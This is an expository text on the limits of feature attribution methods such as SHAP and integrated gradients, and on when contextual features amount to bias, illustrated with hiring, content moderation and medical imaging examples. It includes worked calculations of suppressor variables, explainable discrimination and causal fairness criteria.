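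*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model adjusts for age, and so gives it weight even though older people are no more likely to have the disease.

The sign of an attribution can mislead as well. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against their doctor's instructions. Their blood glucose is

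glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where "diabetes" is 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for the others. A reading of 129 is typical of a healthy patient who ate 110 grams of carbohydrates, and also of a diabetic patient who ate 10 grams. For a given reading, a bigger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely. The conditional Shapley values for carbohydrates are negative when the breakfast was large, which someone could misread as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Statisticians call this *collider bias*: two unrelated causes, here breakfast and diabetes, become associated once we know their common effect.

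### How much weight a suppressor can receive

Haufe and colleagues also analyse a case in which the correction is imperfect. The label *y* is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives two features:

*x*₁ = *y* + *n*₁,
*x*₂ = *n*₂.

The noise terms *n*₁ and *n*₂ are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *c*. Only *x*₁ contains any information about the label. But because the noise terms are correlated, *x*₂ helps to estimate *n*₁. The best estimate is (*c* × *s*₁/*s*₂) × *x*₂, and the best linear classifier subtracts it from *x*₁. The ratio of the two weights is therefore

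*w*₂/*w*₁ = −*c* × *s*₁/*s*₂.

If the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, then *s*₁ is 0.894, *s*₂ is 0.707 and the ratio is −1.01. The uninformative feature gets slightly more weight than the informative one. Adding *x*₂ to a classifier that uses only *x*₁ raises its accuracy from about 87% to about 97%, although *x*₂ alone predicts no better than chance.

An interventional Shapley value multiplies a feature's weight by the feature's distance from its average, so attributions also depend on how much each feature varies. *x*₂ varies less than *x*₁, and its average contribution is about half as large. It would still have a prominent bar in a plot of the attributions, even though it is unrelated to the label.

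### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for methods that people use to diagnose models or data. A method has the *statistical association property* if it gives importance only to features that are associated with the label:

*e*ⱼ indicates importance ⇒ *x*ⱼ and *y* are statistically dependent,

where *e*ⱼ is the attribution of feature *j*. They list these methods as lacking the property:

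- gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation
- LIME
- Shapley values, including both the interventional and the conditional form of SHAP
- counterfactual explanations, which look for changes to an input that would change the decision
- permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when one shuffles a feature's values
- partial dependence plots
- pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness that removes the highest-ranked pixels

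Haufe and colleagues add that the result for Shapley values may depend on how the expected score is defined. Martin and Haufe mention that an earlier paper, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), found no attribution to the suppressor for one version, but they say this holds only for that paper's example and one approximation.

Tests that remove features cannot expose the problem, because removing *x*₂ in the Gaussian example lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%. Choosing a readable model doesn't solve it either. Haufe and colleagues point out that additive models, such as Amsterdam's Smart Check, can be misread in the same way. A steep curve for the number of addresses would show that the score depends on that number, but not that people with more addresses are more likely to deserve an investigation.

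### A correction that looks like a prejudice

A large attribution for a sensitive attribute may therefore have an innocent explanation. Suppose the wording of an employer's aptitude test lowers women's scores by 5 points, although men and women do the job equally well. An accurate hiring model would add 5 points for women. An auditor who saw the resulting attribution for sex might insist that the company remove the feature, which would make the model rank women too low.

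Haufe and colleagues say that when a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute, someone still has to find out whether the model uses the attribute to predict performance or to cancel an irrelevant influence. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks. If a watermark is equally common in every class, a model may use it only to cancel irrelevant influences on the rest of the image. Attributions alone cannot distinguish such a model from one that has learned a shortcut, and trying to "correct" it could make it worse.

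A counterfactual test doesn't settle whether a classifier is biased either. In the harshness example, replacing an author whose habit is 1 with one whose habit is 5 lowers the estimated hostility of the same post from 6 to 2. Although this looks like strong evidence of bias, the average score across real posts is the same for authors with harsh and mild habits, because habitually harsh authors also write harsher posts and the two effects cancel. A group outcome test would therefore find no difference. A large effect in the first test and none in the second suggests that the classifier is correcting for the author's habit.

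Checking whether the attribute predicts the label by itself also helps to identify suppressors. By this check, the author data in the study by Mosca and colleagues are not a suppressor, because one user had written nearly all the racist tweets and the author's vocabulary was therefore strongly associated with the label. The classifier also raised the score of an author with a hateful history, which suggests that it was not correcting for habitual harshness, since such a correction would have lowered the score.

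This check depends on the labels. If the employer's performance ratings were prejudiced against women, sex would predict the ratings even if sex had nothing to do with actual performance. The check can also miss features that matter only in combination, as Martin and Haufe point out. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. The coins together determine the label, but neither predicts it alone.

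Martin and Haufe propose a modified Shapley value that avoids collider bias and still accounts for combinations of features. It measures one feature's importance as if someone had set the other features to their values rather than observed them. In the breakfast example, setting the glucose reading by hand would reveal nothing about diabetes, so carbohydrates correctly receive zero. But calculating this value requires knowing which variables cause which, and an auditor of a moderation classifier with thousands of words as inputs will rarely know that.

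### The case for reporting the correction

Some researchers would not consider it an error to give importance to a suppressor. The classifier's output changes when someone enters a different history, so an explanation of the classifier should include the history. Janzing and colleagues hold that attributions should describe how the program's output depends on its inputs, whatever the causal relations in the world. Chen and colleagues likewise think it is best for most explanations to be true to the model. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* emphasises a rule called Dummy, which requires zero attribution for features the function ignores, but not for features unrelated to the label. These three papers mainly discuss proxies, but their reasoning applies equally to suppressors.

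They are right about what an explanation of a model should contain. If the platform has recorded an author's habit incorrectly, the author may be flagged for a harmless post and needs to know that the history affected the decision. Northside would also break its promise by using the history, even if only to make the scores more accurate. An explanation that left out the history because it doesn't predict hostility would be useless in both cases.

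Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different explanations. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses, including suppressors. They object to concluding from this that a highlighted feature must predict the label, or that the model must be prejudiced. An explanation that lacks the statistical association property can still be a sound description of the model, but it doesn't justify either conclusion.

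### An impossibility theorem

An attribution can mislead even someone who only wants to know how the model behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods, attributions may be no better than random guessing for inferring how a small change in one feature would affect the model's output, such as whether the output would rise or stay the same.

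The theorem applies to methods with two properties. The first is completeness, here measured from the model's average output over the baseline data:

Σⱼ *φ*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f*(*X*).

The second property is *linearity*, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

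The result also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline data lie outside the range of changes that interests the user. The family of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in any specified way within that range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for linear models the usual methods do show how the output responds.

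Now suppose the user wants to distinguish behaviour A from behaviour B, and decides by any rule that looks only at the attributions. The rule's *specificity* is its probability of correctly answering "A", for whichever model with behaviour A gives it the most trouble. Its *sensitivity* is the corresponding probability for "B". The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

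The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. Suppose a classifier uses only the share of an author's past posts that moderators have removed, and this author's share is 0.5. Model A gives a score of 0.6 to everyone with a share between 0.4 and 0.6. Model B's score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 over the same range, passing through 0.6 at a share of 0.5. We can choose both models' scores outside this range so that each model's average over all authors is 0.3. By completeness, both attributions are then 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. A small change in the author's record would change the score in model B but not in model A, and we cannot tell from the attribution which model we have.

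The same construction works for any other value of the attribution, including zero. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't establish that the model ignores a feature, and a positive one doesn't establish that increasing the feature would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results.

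### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst-case models in a family, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways, the first of which is to consider very simple models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction for the model's response in at least a quarter of cases.

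Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they tested whether the attributions could predict if raising the feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

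The image results have little bearing on most audits because each feature was a single pixel. Changing one pixel hardly affects a network's output, and an auditor would want to know about a whole hospital tag. The results for tables are more worrying, since credit and welfare models use the same kind of data. But the tests concern small changes, whereas SHAP compares a case with the average of the reference data. SHAP may make this comparison correctly and still be a poor guide to what would happen if an applicant's income rose slightly.

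Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and answering it by running the model on changed inputs. They prove that this works if the output cannot change too abruptly. Suppose it changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least *ε* within a distance *δ*. With *n* randomly chosen changes, the specificity is 1 and

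sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ.

If *L* is 1, *ε* is 0.01 and *δ* is 0.05, five runs of the model give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows very quickly when features can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% would take about 20,000 runs. The tests on Rotterdam's model avoided needing so many runs by comparing a few specific values, such as good and poor Dutch, instead of searching every combination.

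### Why identity words gave better results

Wang and colleagues found that some attributions identify biased hate speech decisions fairly well. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover their most successful methods, occlusion and gradient norms, because they are not complete. An identity word also doesn't vary continuously, since replacing "Black" with "white" is a discrete change.

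Averaging the integrated gradients values for each word preserves completeness up to a constant factor. This version still tracked individual unfairness moderately well for BERT, though hardly at all for Qwen3-4B. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee for every model but doesn't prevent a method from working on a particular classifier. An auditor can test whether it does by running identity swaps on a sample of decisions and checking whether the attributions agree with the results.

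### Accurate explanations of accurate models

A better explanation method would not remove every difficulty. Oh and Jin (2026) conclude in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even perfect predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation would not show that a model reaches its answers for the reasons that make them true.

The first example is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of the body, and swapping these markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals. The explanations were faithful, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lungs. Researchers needed to know something about X-rays and where the images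 had come from to recognise that the markers were irrelevant.

The second example is harder to detect. Suppose sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital that can supply data. A model that recognises the position and a model that recognises the disease would then make identical predictions, and testing at more hospitals could not tell them apart. A sick patient lying in the position typical of healthy patients would. Researchers could create such a case by editing an image, or look for a ward where everyone lies in the same position. Either way, they must already suspect that position matters and know how to change it without changing the signs of disease.

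Oh and Jin are concerned with scientists who want to learn how a disease works. An auditor has an easier task, because showing that a model relies on the patient's position requires only the model and some edited images. Similarly, an auditor can show that a moderation classifier relies on an author's followers by entering the same post with a different list of followers. More test data would not reveal whether the classifier used the words or the followers if the people who follow a certain account wrote the abusive posts in every available collection.

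## When a contextual feature is a bias and when it is a legitimate signal

Suppose an auditor has shown that a moderation classifier raises the score of a post when the thread around it is heated. The explanation is faithful, and moving the same post to a calm thread lowers the score. Whether this dependence is a fault depends on four questions:

1. Does the association between heated threads and abuse hold in other places and at other times?
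2. What causes it?
3. Does the label "abusive" measure what it should?
4. Do law and ethics permit the platform to use the thread in this way?

We can't answer any of these questions with an attribution, because it is calculated from the classifier, an input and some reference data. The reference data don't include next year's threads. They may show that heated threads and abuse labels occur together, but not why. Haufe and colleagues add that methods without the statistical association property can't identify *confounders*, variables that influence both the inputs and the label. Shapley values are calculated without the labels, and methods that do use labels treat them as correct. The formula doesn't include laws or promises.

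A feature can predict well and still be unacceptable to use. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders) describes a consultancy firm that rejected job candidates with criminal records. Criminal records were correlated with race, and a court found the practice discriminatory because a conviction was not relevant to the screening.

### The same gap with different causes

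Suppose the classifier flags 30% of posts in heated threads and 10% of posts in calm ones, whichever group the author belongs to. Group A writes 60% of its posts in heated threads, and group B writes 20%.

| | Heated threads | Calm threads | All threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A's posts | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Share of group B's posts | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Flagged, group A | 30% | 10% | 22% |
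| Flagged, group B | 30% | 10% | 14% |

Group A's overall rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%, and group B's is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. The classifier flags both groups equally often within each type of thread, so thread type accounts for the whole 8-percentage-point gap.

If members of group A like to argue about politics and write more insults when they do, the gap reflects what they post, and the platform could reasonably accept it. But if they are in heated threads because other people attack them there, being attacked makes them more likely to be flagged.

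The labels could also be wrong. Suppose half of the flagged posts in heated threads are acceptable replies to an attack that hurried annotators labelled abusive, and all the other flags are correct. The classifier then wrongly flags 9% of group A's posts and 3% of group B's. A comparison within heated threads would not reveal this difference, because the classifier wrongly flags 15% of each group's posts there. A test against the annotators' labels would count these mistakes as correct. In all these cases, the classifier could have the same scores and attributions for thread type.

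### Subtracting the part that a permitted variable explains

Žliobaitė and colleagues turned this kind of arithmetic into a method in 2011. They start with the difference in acceptance rates between two groups, *m* and *f*:

*D*(all) = P(accepted | *m*) − P(accepted | *f*).

A law or an expert then names a variable *e* that may justify a difference, such as the degree programme an applicant chose. The explained part of the difference is

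*D*(explained) = Σᵢ [P(*e*ᵢ | *m*) − P(*e*ᵢ | *f*)] × P*(accepted | *e*ᵢ),

where P*(accepted | *e*ᵢ) is the average of the two groups' acceptance rates in programme *i*. The researchers call the remainder "bad discrimination". In the thread example, with flags in place of acceptances, the explained part is 0.4 × 30% − 0.4 × 10% = 8 points, and nothing remains.

An invented university that receives applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men illustrates the method. Medicine attracts 80% of the women and 20% of the men, and the rest apply for computer science. If medicine accepts 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, regardless of sex, the university accepts 24% of the women and 36% of the men, and the choice of programme explains the whole difference. If medicine instead accepts 15% of the women and 25% of the men, and computer science accepts 35% and 45%, the overall rates are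 19% and 41%. The choice of programme explains 12 points of this 22-point gap, and the other 10 are bad discrimination.

These figures depend on how one estimates the acceptance rates a fair university would have. If one used each programme's actual overall rate (17% for medicine and 43% for computer science), the explained part would rise to 15.6 points and only 6.4 would count as bad. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this option because it makes the programme that women prefer look more selective than it would be without the bias.

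The best-known real example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants to its graduate programmes in 1973. Within departments, there was a small bias in favour of women, but women had more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) make a similar argument about education in hiring in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*. An employer that selects for education may accept more men, but they consider such a difference neither undesirable nor illegal.

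The main objection to the method is that the permitted variable may itself be a product of discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues rule this out by assuming that past decision-makers discriminated only by looking at a person's sex. If a university had kept medicine small because mostly women wanted to study it, the method would count the resulting gap as explained. It would also find no bad discrimination in the thread example even if group A were under constant attack.

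The result also depends on which variable one permits. In a standard income dataset, a large part of the gap between men and women disappears if one permits "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife". Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that this variable is almost equivalent to gender, but leave the decision to lawyers. They consider working hours a better justification. However, the men worked only 16% more hours than the women on average and earned 2.8 times as much, so hours alone are unlikely to justify most of the difference.

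### Proxies and resolving variables

A *causal graph* shows how a sensitive attribute could influence a decision, using an arrow from each cause to its effects. For instance, one arrow might run from an author's group to the type of thread they write in, and another from the type of thread to the flag. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) ask people to mark two kinds of variable on the graph. A *resolving variable* is one that the attribute influences in a way the people marking the graph accept as fair, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. A *proxy*, in their narrower sense, is one that the attribute influences and that should not affect the decision, such as a name.

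These marks allow for a strict and a lenient standard. Under the strict one, every path of arrows from the attribute to the decision counts as discrimination unless it passes through a resolving variable. The lenient one accepts every path except those through a proxy. A decision *R* meets the lenient standard for a proxy *P* if, for any two values *p* and *p*′,

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′)),

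where "do" means that someone sets the proxy to that value rather than just observing it.

In the thread example, the only path from the group to the flag runs through the thread type. The classifier meets the strict standard if the platform marks the thread type as resolving, but fails even the lenient one if the platform marks it as a proxy, because moving a post from a calm thread to a heated one makes a flag more likely. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes these marks as deliberate judgments about which causal influences are fair.

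The approach requires a correct graph, which is often hard to obtain, as Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor who leaves out the attacks that draw group A into heated threads will find it much easier to regard the thread type as a fair explanation. But drawing the graph forces people to state such assumptions, which others can then challenge.

Statistics can't always settle a disagreement about the causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations in which the attributes, features, outcomes and predictions have the same joint distribution. In one, the sensitive attribute affects a qualification, and the outcome depends only on the qualification. In the other, the attribute affects the outcome directly, and the best predictor adds the attribute to another feature. If we accept the qualification as a resolving variable, only the second predictor discriminates.

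The same is true of conditional Shapley values, because they depend only on that distribution and the scores of real cases. Interventional Shapley values can show which inputs a program uses, but not how those inputs influence one another in the world.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes how one model made of readable rules learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

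The project's neural networks were more accurate than the simpler logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 on one dataset. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they assumed the networks had also learned the asthma rule, and they had no way to see what other dangerous rules the networks contained.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data on 14,199 of these patients with an additive model, similar to the one Amsterdam later used for welfare applications. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 compared with 0.843), and asthma again lowered the predicted risk.

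Testing the model at more hospitals might not have exposed the problem, because the association should hold wherever doctors treat asthma patients as intensively. The label records who died after treatment, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know who would be in danger without treatment. If the hospital acted on the prediction, it would deny asthma patients the care that had kept earlier ones alive. The same model could legitimately use asthma to forecast how many patients will die under existing care.

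The readable model made the dependence easy to see, but recognising the danger took medical knowledge. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause but recommend further investigation before anyone changes those parts of the model.

An expert can repair the model by setting the contribution of asthma to zero or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Retraining the model without asthma is less predictable, because the contributions of correlated features may change. For instance, part of the misleading effect might shift to wheezing.

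### Hip fractures and hospital scanners

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays to detect fractures, which it did with an AUC of 0.78. Similar networks could also identify from an X-ray the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). To measure how much the fracture predictions depended on such factors, the researchers selected test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike.

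| Patients with and without fractures matched by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus the scanner, department and other hospital details | 0.52 |

The last value is no better than guessing, so the network had mostly recognised the circumstances in which doctors take X-rays of broken hips. The fractures may have been hard for it to detect, since only 572 of the training images showed one and the researchers had shrunk every image to 299 by 299 pixels.

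They also tested a model by Gale and others that first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept much more image detail. Its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching, although fewer patient and hospital variables were available for matching. This suggests that a model doesn't have to rely on context for this task.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully automatic system can benefit from contextual information, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone knows the system uses it. This argument is reasonable for age, since older people break their hips more often everywhere. It is less convincing for the scanner, because the association between scanner and fractures depends on how a hospital assigns patients to scanners. A new machine or procedure could remove that association without warning.

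The researchers are more concerned about systems that advise a radiologist. If a score already reflects a patient's recent fall and the radiologist also takes it into account, the fall counts twice. They simulated this by combining the network's score with patient details as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A single model that allowed for the overlap reached 0.86. With hospital details included, the figures were 0.90 and 0.91. The loss was small in this simulation, but a radiologist can't correct for the overlap without knowing about it.

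### Race and age in medical images

A network *encodes* an attribute if one can predict the attribute from its internal representations, whether or not the network uses the attribute in its decisions. Networks can easily pick up race from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally consider impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

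The researchers could not find the source of this information. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. One ninth of an image usually gave almost the same performance as the whole image. When the researchers covered the regions that heatmaps highlighted, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67, so some of the information lay outside those regions.

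Other types of image may contain less information about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of race from heart ultrasound videos were less accurate, did not generalize well to other institutions and appeared to come from known confounders.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested whether encoding an attribute makes a diagnosis unfair. They gave a diagnostic network a second task, such as predicting the patient's age, and varied how strongly this task influenced training. Positive values strengthened the network's encoding of the attribute, and negative values weakened it. For each diagnosis, they trained 125 versions and checked whether those that encoded the attribute more strongly were less fair, meaning their error rates differed more between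 patients of different ages or races. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with less fairness.

| Diagnosis and training data | Attribute | Correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lungs, larger age difference between sick and healthy | Age | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, balanced by age | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
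| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

How well a model encoded age was, by itself, a poor guide to its fairness. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after training on the balanced data, but by 47% after training on the data with the larger age difference.

In the acne example, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The network encoded age and missed acne more often in older people, but Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't seem to explain this difference. Their evidence is thin, because the correlation of 0.18 is almost as large as the 0.22 that they accept as a sign of a shortcut in the original lung data. The two results fall just on either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

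Age can also be a legitimate signal, because the risk of many diseases depends on it. Brown and colleagues therefore count its influence as a shortcut only if it reduces fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide how much improvement is considerable. The decision is easy for race when the model detects enlarged hearts, because some versions of the model were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

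Requiring a network to encode no sensitive attributes would be impractical. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, notes that researchers can often recover these attributes from a network's representations. Removing the direction in the representations that corresponds to an attribute may still leave traces of it.

### Dogs on beaches

The background of a photograph rarely raises legal or ethical questions, so whether a classifier should use it depends mainly on whether its association with the label will last. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) presents about 152,000 realistic generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of places. In the hardest version, the training pictures showed bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches or in snow, and labradors and corgis only in mountains or deserts. The test pictures swapped the two pairs of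 backgrounds. An ordinary network classified only 47% of them correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The best of five methods designed for such changes reached 58%.

Lynch and colleagues illustrate the problem with animals that live in different regions in summer and swap regions in winter. The background would help a classifier in one season and mislead it in the other. If a camera always watched the same beach and the animals there stayed the same, a classifier could use the background to good effect.

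They don't consider all use of context harmful, since people rely on it too. In their view, it becomes harmful when the background alone can make the classifier report an animal that isn't in the picture. By the same standard, a moderation classifier could use a heated thread to interpret an ambiguous remark, but the thread alone should not get a harmless post flagged.

### Dialect and identity words

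A toxicity label records an annotator's opinion, which can be biased. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 posts in a minority dialect, of which 100 are abusive. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect label all 100 correctly, but also label 90 of the 900 acceptable posts as abusive. A classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly scores 100%, while one that judges every post correctly scores only 91%. More data from similar annotators would show the same pattern, so the association between the dialect and abuse would look stable. To find the errors, the platform would need people who know the dialect to relabel the posts. Amsterdam's fraud model had a similar weakness, because its labels came from earlier investigations.

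Identity words can cause unfair decisions even when every label is correct. If people often attack Muslims online, the word "Muslim" will appear in many comments that really are abusive. A classifier may then raise the score of any comment containing the word, as BERT seemed to do in the tests by Ravuru and Srivastava. The association is real, but it comes from the attackers' behaviour. A Muslim who uses the word in a comment about a religious holiday would be more likely to be flagged because other people use it in abuse.

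Additional context may reduce such errors. In *Tackling racial bias in automated online hate detection*, Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale (2022) built classifiers that detect hateful users. In a group of African-American users, a classifier that ignored social connections wrongly flagged 26 people, one that used a few hand-made measures of those connections wrongly flagged 13, and one that learned from the whole network flagged none.

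This is a strong argument against assuming that contextual features always harm minorities. However, the zero doesn't measure how many hateful users the classifier missed, and the result depends on the original labels being right. The classifier also judged accounts, and social connections are more relevant to an account than to a single post. A classifier that judges posts could penalise people for those same connections, as the author swap suggested.

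### Arguments for and against removing context

Removing a contextual feature prevents a classifier from using it directly. This is the obvious first step for a platform that has promised to judge posts by their words alone, and outsiders can easily check whether the feature was removed. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving out a proxy is enough to avoid discrimination based on it if the proxy doesn't influence any of the remaining features. But this condition often fails, as when a heated thread affects the words people use.

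Other features can also take the place of a removed one. Žliobaitė and colleagues simulated admissions decisions for 20,000 university applicants, with a bias against women but equal standards in both programmes. A classifier trained without the applicants' sex learned to use their choice of programme instead, because it indicated who was a woman. This effect disappeared only when men and women chose the programmes equally often.

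Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call such a change in the influence of associated features *induced discrimination*. In a hiring example from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, when the developers leave out race, the model begins to use whether a candidate attended a public or private institution, which is associated with race.

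Explanations help here because an auditor can compare a feature's attributions before and after the removal. *Towards Explainable and Fair Supervised Learning* used SHAP for this kind of measurement and found that even methods designed to make models fair can cause indirect discrimination.

Removing a feature can also make a classifier less accurate, sometimes for the people the removal was meant to protect, such as the African-American users in the study by Ahmed and colleagues. When Brown and colleagues reduced the information about age in models that detect fluid around the lungs, fairness appeared to improve slightly, but overall performance fell. They also note that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so ignoring sex and skin tone may lead to worse diagnoses. But a model that relies too heavily on them is likely to miss breast cancer in men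 and melanoma in people with dark skin.

Instead of removing a contextual feature, developers can sometimes use it to correct for an unfair influence, much as a classifier can subtract an author's habitual harshness. If heated threads make everyone's language harsher, a classifier that knows the thread type can allow for this, which would help group A if it is under attack. One that sees only the words would tend to judge group A too severely. Kilbertus and colleagues derive the general form of the correction for simple linear models:

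*R* = *λ*(*X* − *βP*).

Here *X* is the post's harshness, *P* is 1 for a heated thread and 0 for a calm one, *β* is the effect of a heated thread on harshness, and *λ* sets the scale of the score.

*β* is hard to estimate. If people who write harshly also seek out heated threads, the average difference between heated and calm threads will be larger than the effect of the threads themselves, and subtracting that difference would excuse some harshness that comes from the writers.

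Another option is to change the training data. When Brown and colleagues balanced the ages of patients with and without fluid around the lungs, the models became fairer, and their average AUC went from 0.882 to 0.883. But neither balancing the data nor correcting for the thread would help if annotators had labelled acceptable replies as abusive, because the classifier would still learn their mistakes.
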